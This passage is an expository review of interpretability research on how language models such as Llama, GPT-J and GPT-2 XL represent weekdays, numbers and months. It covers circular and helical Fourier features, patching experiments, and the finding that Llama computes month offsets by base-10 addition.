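Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, using the Jacobian. This is a matrix J whose entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in coordinate i of the layer 28 activation per unit of change in coordinate j at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm,

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²),

summarises how strongly a small change in any direction affects the later activation. Shinkle and Heimersheim had computed a similar norm for individual MLPs and found that it rose sharply at the boundaries between plateaus. Low values should therefore mark the regions that the model treats as a single state.

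The researchers computed the norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. In Llama, the norm had seven minima, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

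| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction outside the days' subspace | All directions (norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

In the two larger models, Llama and Mistral, the ratios along the ring are strong evidence against an evenly responsive circle. A self-contained state should be stable in every direction, so the other columns also matter. On that measure, the effect is modest in these two models and absent in GPT-2 XL.

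Part of the pattern comes from the output vocabulary, which has separate tokens for the seven days. Steering around the ring considerably changes these tokens' scores, even when the model is very unlikely to produce them. Excluding all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) made the effect much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Tokens unrelated to weekdays also showed the pattern.

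Gupta and colleagues add that the causes of plateaus are still unclear, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations that real text produces. The high sensitivity in the arcs could also depend on the choice of spline, since a different curve would pass through different points. Their search for inputs that land between the days is therefore an important second line of evidence.

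### Time of day

If the circle represents continuous time, changing the hour should move an activation around it. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours. The hour had a large effect on the activation at the day's token, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle, and the main direction for clock time was at 88° to that plane.

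Within the plane, they found the same shifts as Engels and colleagues, with early times nearer the previous day and late times nearer the next. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. If the angle followed the clock, times close to midnight should be almost halfway to the next day, or roughly 25° from the day's centre. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size, so the shifts may have nothing to do with the hour.

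The researchers then tested whether moving the model's activation between days on the circle affects its predictions. They took prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted. Steering the activation up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction outside the circle that separates "late" from "early" moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day at this token, but in a different direction from the day of the week.

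### Uncertainty between days

The arcs could instead represent uncertainty, with a point between Monday and Tuesday meaning that either is possible. This would fit Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, in which probability moved between neighbouring days. To test this idea, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied how strongly the wording favoured one day, and chose weekdays that were one, two or three days apart.

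As the wording became more balanced between the two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. When the wording was evenly split, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% shorter than when the prompt was certain about the day. Their angle from the nearest day hardly changed. Once the wording favoured the second day, most activations were close to the line from the centre to that day, and they moved outwards again as that day became more likely.

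This fits Olah's view that length encodes intensity, and it avoids the confusion that adding the vectors for two days would cause. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same overall pattern. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. In the five additional sets of prompts, the clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, and a continuous arc would be most plausible for those pairs.

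### Weekdays in ordinary text

Time and uncertainty are only two possible meanings for the arcs, so the researchers also ran a broader search. They collected 49,678 web excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and analysed the rest.

At first, the arcs between the days did not look empty, because the activations for neighbouring days overlapped. The activations for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The preceding text could have caused this scatter by turning the activation towards another day or by shifting all seven days together.

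To separate the two, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and averaged the activations for all seven days. They then subtracted this average from each activation to remove any shift that the days share. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters at the positions of the days. Context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

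These models process text from left to right, and the researchers measured the activation at the day's name. In a phrase like "Monday morning", the activation at "Monday" can't contain any information about "morning". The test therefore misses one of the most common ways to specify a time within a day in English. The clock-time experiment partly makes up for this because it put the time first.

The evidence favours seven states over a continuous circle in Llama, the model in which Gupta and colleagues ran the tests of time, uncertainty and ordinary text. The best-supported transformation is therefore a shift by whole days. Still, Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circular arrangement as an accident.

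### Fairer tests of continuity

Weekdays are a poor test of continuity because there are only seven of them, each with its own name. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a concept that varies continuously, such as colour. Temperature and age would also be suitable.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted layer 19 activations of Llama 3.1 8B for about 900 colour codes, 150 temperatures and 99 ages. Similar values had nearby activations, and steering between values changed the output smoothly. Steering between temperatures, for instance, moved the model's description of the weather through words ranging from "freezing" to "burning". However, steering from Wednesday to Thursday also changed the output smoothly, so this test can't distinguish a continuous concept from a discrete one. They say their use of the word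 "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope.

A stronger test would combine the two approaches by fitting a curve to some of the temperatures, checking whether the others fall where it predicts, and measuring whether sensitivity is even along it. Colour could also show whether a model supports rotation by any angle, because hue is circular, while temperature and age have two ends and could show only continuity. Dates would allow a finer test of the calendar. Modell and colleagues found that the days of the year form a rough loop in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors.

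## Numbers represented by Fourier features

Numbers are a harder test of a feature family than weekdays because there are many more of them. Llama 3's vocabulary has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, and one rule, "add one", should map each integer to the next. Researchers have found evidence that language models implement this rule by rotating several circles at once, each by a different angle.

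A Fourier feature is one such circle. It encodes a number n as the pair of coordinates

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T),

where T is the period, the number of steps in a full turn. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same point and the angle gives the last digit. With a period of 2, each step is half a turn, so the angle shows whether the number is odd or even.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

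For any period, the angle for a + b is the angle for a plus the angle for b. The table shows this for 27 + 38, with whole turns removed.

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 38 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | The last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | The last two digits are 65 |

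A network that uses Fourier features has the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. Trigonometry gives a way to get from the coordinates for 27 and 38 to those for 65:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

At period 10, the first formula gives (−0.31 × 0.31) − (−0.95 × −0.95), which is −1 up to rounding, and −1 is the cosine of 180°. Both formulas multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, so a network can't compute them just by adding vectors. The sum of the two vectors points halfway between them, at 270°, which would correspond to a last digit of 7.5.

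Adding k rotates the circle of period T by k/T of a full turn. The choice of k determines the rotation of every circle, so one short rule covers all thousand numbers.

Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 65 from 5 or 75, because they all return to their starting points after ten steps. A period of 100 separates those three numbers, but it gives 87 + 78 = 165 the same angle as 65, which is 234°. The model therefore needs a longer period, or a component that grows with the number, to represent the number's overall size.

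A measure of size is not enough either, because it would have to be very precise. At period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 65 into 66. If the period-10 circle has fixed the last digit as 5, the period-100 circle only has to be accurate to within 18°. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested how well size works alone in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to its representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line fitted closely (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

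### From modular addition to language models

The first evidence came from small transformers trained on modular addition. Ziming Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that one-layer transformers generalised to new sums when they arranged the numbers in circles. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that added numbers modulo 113, and proposed that it combined the angles of its two inputs. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock" algorithm.

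Zhong and colleagues also found that some networks add numbers on a circle by a different method, which they called "pizza". It starts from half the summed angle and doubles it. In the example above, doubling the halfway direction of 270° gives 540°, which is again 180°.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic features for ordinary addition, which language models learn mainly from text. A circle is a less obvious choice here than for modular addition, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of new questions correctly.

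To see what each layer contributed, the researchers converted its output directly into scores for the possible answers. Some layers favoured every number close to 108, the right answer. Others favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. For instance, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that the short waves were concentrated at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108.

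Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves from one type of layer at a time, counting periods up to about 10 as short and the rest as long. Removing the long waves from the MLPs reduced accuracy to 36%, and the model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing them from the attention layers left accuracy at 99%. The short waves mattered more in the attention layers, where removing them reduced accuracy to 78% and caused errors smaller than 6. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they were removed only from the MLPs.

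This suggests that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention mainly works out its remainders. The division isn't strict, because removing the short waves from both reduced accuracy to 27%, much lower than when they were removed from attention alone.

The number embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, had peaks at the same four periods. These peaks appear to come from pretraining on text. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on addition from a random start, it developed no such peaks and reached only 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54%. When they gave the smaller model pretrained embeddings and started everything else from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings therefore contain something useful for addition, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is the waves or something else in them.

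### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles and the measure of size in one formula. They modelled the activation at the token for a number a as

h(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)],

where C is a matrix that places these components in the model's activation space. With a single period, this describes a helix, which goes round as it moves steadily along an axis. With several periods, it is a generalised helix whose circles share one axis.

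The researchers used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together with the linear term give nine components. They chose 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in GPT-J's activations, and 100 partly because we count in tens. The peaks are somewhat fragile, since the one at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. Fitting the formula was therefore only a first step, and they relied on patching to show that the model used it.

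Each test gave GPT-J a sum such as a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the helix formula's prediction for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to a + b. For comparison, other tests patched in the whole activation for a, its top nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, or a ninth-degree polynomial in a. The tests also covered other tasks. The table gives each substitute's effect at its best layer, as a percentage of the whole activation's best effect. A figure above 100% means the substitute had more effect than the whole activation.

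| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation. It also had a larger effect than the principal components, so it seems to capture what matters for this task. The principal components did better at division, multiplication and solving the equation. GPT-J's representation of a number therefore probably contains more than the helix.

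Several controls make it unlikely that the formula was flexible enough to fit anything. It still worked on numbers the researchers left out of the fit, and it failed when they shuffled the order of the numbers. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, and each of those numbers landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J uses a version of the clock algorithm:

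1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The main evidence is a patching test in which, at some layers, the nine-component helix for a + b predicted the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. Individual neurons also fit the account. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts, and the inputs to these neurons were periodic in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods.

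The researchers found the helices for a and b going into the middle MLPs and the helix for a + b coming out, but could not isolate the trigonometric formula in between, which includes the crucial multiplication. They note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in their small network either. This is a serious gap because networks can also add with the pizza algorithm.

It can also be unclear which quantity a shape represents. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle that seems to represent the answer's last digit could instead represent this partial product. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, using the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark (GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They removed the directions for related quantities from the activation at the equals sign, then fitted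 the shape again. They called a shape "inherited" if the evidence for it did not improve.

By this standard, 81% of the 1,330 shapes they tested were inherited. Their rule is strict, because it also counts a shape as inherited if the model builds it entirely from related quantities, as it might when calculating an answer. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others, so the result is a reason to label shapes cautiously and doesn't imply that models ignore them. Where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was always a torus, which combines two circles, or a helix whose radius changes with the number. Kumar and colleagues think this refines the helix account.

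### Whether models converge on the same periods

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The peaks also appeared in models that aren't transformers, in GloVe's word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

A peak is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about remainders. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained linear probes to read each number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings but stayed at chance on those of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10.

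The strength of the peaks depends on how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, not on how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages. If the scatter is large in the same directions, the ten groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can do better than chance only if the embeddings have some strength at period T or its harmonics, but that no amount of strength there guarantees the probe will succeed.

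The training text also affected the peaks and the probes differently. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the probes performed at chance. When they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated passages, the last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. Useful number features therefore depend partly on the words around the numbers.

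The periods seem to come from how we write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, in different number bases. Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were readable from the model in base 10, and remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but none were readable in base 16. The periods also depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. With sums of up to nine digits, the model had to write its answer in three-digit blocks, each a sum modulo 1,000, and it learned periods of 2, 5 and 10. When the whole answer fit into a single token, the periods varied from run to run.

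*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight trained models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, and found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all of them. The researchers chose 63 because it was the longest list on which the models agreed perfectly, but random words showed no such agreement. They also built a probe from sine waves and trained it on numbers in ordinary sentences. It identified unseen numbers with more than 80% accuracy at most layers of six models, and a similar probe recovered most held-out weekdays and months.

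### What wrong answers reveal

If a model represents remainders and overall size separately, it should sometimes get one right and the other wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors in addition were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of GPT-4's. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28%.

A missed carry would also make the answer ten too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation by checking whether such errors were more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, and found no significant difference. They think the errors come from the final step, where a wave of period 10 also raises the scores of the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer.

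Carries seem to cause errors in Qwen3-4B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model add three ten-digit numbers and measured how close each column was to receiving a different carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the "carry potential" at the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the actual carry, 1.

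Wen and colleagues proposed that the model estimates this potential with some noise before rounding it. As this predicts, errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. A curve based on this idea, with noise of about 0.05, explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. When the researchers pushed activations towards the next carry, the model's answer changed, and activations already close to a boundary needed a smaller push. At the last layer, the digits didn't form a circle, because 0 and 9 were far apart. The circles may therefore be limited to earlier stages of the calculation, or to models that produce an entire number at once.

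The carry explanation doesn't extend to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and found that Wen and colleagues' curve predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line. This model's wrong digits tended to have the correct parity. In the tens column, 92.7% of its 3,542 errors did, compared with about 44% expected from random errors. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one.

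These errors are consistent with a feature of period 2, since a model that stored a digit's parity separately from its exact value could make them. But Bolton and colleagues studied only the answers, not the activations. The effect was also much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, although the last two got so many problems wrong that they may often have been guessing.

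When a model was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues moved its activation towards the wave pattern for the right one. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The method isn't a practical way to fix arithmetic because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but it shows that the model's later layers can use the pattern.

### Digit circuits and heuristics

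Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the same calculations without waves. They argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular remainder. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, and the researchers matched 91% of these to a heuristic. They accept the evidence for Fourier features but consider them part of a more complex mechanism.

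Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that models add digit by digit, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. To test this, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Swaps like this produced the expected answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The effects were mostly specific to the intended digit, but the groups were large, averaging about 60% of the neurons in a layer.

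These accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that activates for numbers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 responds to one direction on the period-5 circle, and the activation of a neuron for a range of answers depends on their size. Baeumel and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in their digit groups and suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits.

Fourier peaks in the number embeddings can't show which account is right either. Anything that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it must consist of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The peaks would therefore appear even if a model stored the ten digits as ten unrelated vectors. Tests of the geometry are needed to show that the order of the numbers matters, such as the one in which numbers landed in their expected positions on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle.

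The accounts conflict over carrying. In 27 + 38, a circuit for the tens digit calculates 2 + 3 = 5 and needs a carry to reach 6. The period-100 circle gives 65 without a separate carry. Baeumel and colleagues tested what happens when a swap introduces a carry. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the units neurons' activity with that from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry. The probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582, which includes both. Other sums showed the same pattern.

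If the model had combined the new last digit with a smooth estimate of size, we might have expected 582, which is closer to 578. The result therefore favours a separate tens digit, at least in Llama 3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the clock algorithm was strongest in GPT-J and weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which they suspect also uses other methods. Different models may well add in different ways, even when they represent numbers with the same periods.

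## How Llama works out six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle. They also found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle six steps. A language model can therefore represent a family of features without using the family's transformation to calculate anything, so showing that a model computes by rotation requires more evidence than finding the circle.

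Both methods give the right answer. On a circle of twelve months, August is at 240°, and moving six months, or half a turn, leads to 60°, which is February's position. With ordinary addition, the model has to represent 8 + 6 = 14 before reducing it to 2, the number for February. Rotation doesn't require this intermediate step because 2 and 14 are the same point on the month circle.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the result surprising because researchers had expected models to do calendar sums by rotating around their calendar circles. Rotation was a natural guess, since small networks trained on modular addition combine angles.

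### Questions that cross the end of the year

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, using every starting point and offsets of up to two full cycles. For offsets within one cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. Most of its mistakes came when the answer lay past the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

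Across all the month questions, Llama made no mistakes when the starting month's number plus the offset was 12 or less. Its accuracy was 68% for sums from 12 to 24 and 31% for sums from 24 to 36. Longer offsets explain only part of this drop. Judging from the figures, even with offsets of twelve months or less, Llama correctly answered only about two-thirds of the questions that crossed the end of the year. Adding four months is the same rotation around a circle from November as from January, so rotation alone wouldn't make the November question harder.

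Accuracy is still weak evidence about Llama's method, because it depends heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama's accuracy fell to 19%. With the prompts and scoring that Engels and colleagues used, the slightly older Llama 3 8B got almost every month question right, so it made few errors on questions that cross the end of the year.

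### Locating the calculation

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month and the offset. This form of patching learns which part of the activation to replace. Suppose the model has to work out two months after April in one prompt and six months after October in another. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying that part of the activation from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

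The method looks for a matrix R whose columns span such a subspace. The patched activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ comes from the prompt that the model is answering and h₂ from the other prompt. Training adjusts R until the swap produces the expected answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers trained separate subspaces for the starting value, the offset and the answer at every layer, always at the last token of the prompt. They then tested each one on 512 new pairs of prompts.

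The clearest change came at the MLP in layer 18. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the expected answer there.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, so the model seems to combine its two inputs here. Plain sums such as "6 + 8 =" show the same pattern at the same layer, although their inputs are harder to swap separately.

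These results show where Llama does the calculation, but not how. Swapping the answer would work equally well whether the subspace held 14, a position on the month circle or the word "February".

### A circle that appears late

If Llama rotated the month circle at layer 18, we might expect to find the answer on a circle there. Feucht and colleagues searched for one with the kind of circular probe Engels and colleagues had used. They found the circle across the layers at the starting month's own token, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

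This delay is evidence against rotation, but not conclusive evidence, because the probes searched only the five principal components with the most variation. Information about the two inputs hid the circle for the answer in Mistral, and it could also have hidden a small circle at layer 18 of Llama.

### Patching between sums and months

Patching activations between calendar questions and plain addition gives better evidence. If Llama represents numbers the same way in both tasks at layer 18, it should be able to use an answer copied from one task in the other.

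Feucht and colleagues first copied the answer from sums into calendar questions, replacing only the part of the activation in the two tasks' answer subspaces. Copying the answer from "6 + 8 =" into any month question should make the model answer February. At layer 18, these swaps produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without patching. The later layers can therefore turn a number into a month.

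Patching in the other direction shows which number the model had produced for the calendar question. When the researchers copied the answer from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to write 14. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of patches gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patches never raised the probability of a month's name.

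After patching, the model wrote different numbers for questions with the same answer. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model wrote 3 for one and 15 for the other. Both sums fall at the same point on the month circle, so a position on the circle could not have produced this difference.

The researchers call the answers that were 100 too high an "echo." Patching from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and the echo was sometimes more probable than the expected sum. The researchers suggest that Llama never needs to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are so small, so the patch would leave that digit undetermined.

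Patching also helps explain Llama's mistakes. Llama gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the answer is June. Among month questions that it answered incorrectly, 63% of patches into addition still gave the correct sum. In these cases, the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed. This fits the lower accuracy on questions that cross the end of the year, where the sum is greater than 12 and must be converted to the number of a month.

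The results for weekdays are less consistent. Sums from weekday questions came out four too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. The researchers chose this shift of four after seeing the results, although the same shift had to fit all the sums. A later experiment worked best with Monday as 2. The researchers suspect that weekdays have no standard numbering for the model to learn, and they don't claim to know how Llama numbers them.

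### Steering with probes trained on addition

If Llama adds months as numbers, the Fourier features it uses for addition should also affect its calendar answers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read the total's position on circles of different periods, focusing on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Applied unchanged to calendar questions, the probes found circles with these base-10 periods at layer 18. Unlike the month circle, the circles with periods 5 and 10 put 2 and 14 at different points.

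The researchers then used the probes to change the total. In "four months after March", the total is 7, so changing it to 6 should make Llama answer June instead of July. For each period T, they set the angle to 2πn′/T, where n′ is the new total, and multiplied the circle's original radius by a factor α. Averaged over all the questions, this moved probability to the intended months, weekdays and hours. The probes were fitted only to addition problems, so this success can't come from fitting them to the calendar questions.

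However, the intervention used α = 10, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. It was also unreliable on individual questions, largely failing on "three months after January" but working for most targets on "seven months after January". The researchers conclude that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles.

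The targets for months also ran only from 1 to 12, so this experiment supports the claim that the model uses base-10 features, but not the claim that it converts 14 to February. The evidence for that conversion comes from patching.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that do the adding. In the MLP of layer 18, they selected neurons whose output lay largely within the answer subspace for plain addition. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. With the same test, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

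They tested the importance of these 28 neurons by setting either the 28 or all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero. The calendar figures below are for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

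The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. Accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute too. The selection probably also misses some neurons with long periods, since keeping only these 28 reduced accuracy mainly on sums of two large numbers.

The neurons fall into groups whose activity rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the total increases. Each neuron's output lies in the plane that the addition probes had found for its period. The selection didn't require this match, so it is good evidence for the Fourier account. Within a group, the outputs add up to a vector at roughly the correct angle for the total. For four hours after 18:00, for instance, the outputs of the period-5 neurons together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

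Two of the neurons have a period of 2 and track whether the total is odd or even. Setting only these two to zero shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. We should expect this if the short periods make up for the imprecision of the long ones.

The neurons also offer a clue about the multiplication needed to combine two angles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLP takes two readings of the activation h and multiplies them:

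output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d.

Here g and u are the directions the neuron reads, d is the direction it writes to, and SiLU is a smooth non-linear function. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons had one reading that depended mainly on the starting hour and another that depended mainly on the offset. In one period-5 neuron, for example, one reading was high when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset was 1 more than a multiple of 5. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this split helps the model combine information from two separate subspaces. That can't be the whole explanation, because in plain addition both readings of every neuron depended on both numbers.

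### What the month circle contributes

Engels and colleagues had shown that moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answer to match. This is compatible with base-10 addition because they moved the activation at the starting month's token, before the addition takes place. If we move August to September there, the model should answer March whether it adds 9 + 6 = 15 or rotates the circle by six months. The intervention therefore shows that the circle can supply the starting month, but not which method the model uses to add.

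The timing also fits. In Llama-3.1-8B, as in the models Engels and colleagues tested, changing the starting month at its own token stops affecting the answer at around layers 15 to 17, just before the addition at layer 18.

The new result counts against Engels and colleagues' tentative suggestion that models produce the answer by combining angles on the calendar circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle for the answer appears only after the sum, so it is more likely a result of the conversion than the way the model adds. The suggestion could still be right for Mistral, which Feucht and colleagues did not test.

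Llama therefore seems to compute with the transformation that relates the numbers, rather than the one that relates the months. Adding six rotates each base-10 circle by its own angle, while the month circle helps to represent the input and perhaps the output. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February. This is the largest gap in their account, because many of the model's mistakes seem to arise in this conversion.

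### Organised structure with no effect

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found the same separation between structure and use within a single activation. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, they gave seven models questions that required the models to infer the offset. One prompt placed a conference between January and March, then ended "This is the same time as between May 13 and". With the three months labeled A, B and C in order, the answer is C + (B − A), which is July here.

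The researchers ran all 1,728 combinations of months and used averages to split the last token's activation into parts. The AB part, for example, contains whatever depends on the combination of A and B and not on either month alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, this part varied mainly with the offset, B − A, and the model relied on it most at layers 15 to 17. At layers 17 to 18, the part that depends on all three months began to vary with the answer, and the model relied on that part instead. When the researchers removed the AB part at layer 15, the three-month part did not develop normally at layer 18.

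The parts for the other two pairs also varied neatly with the differences between their months, but removing them barely changed the model's accuracy. Prompts that only listed three months produced similar patterns, though these made up little of the activation. An activation involved in the calculation can therefore also contain orderly patterns that don't affect the answer.

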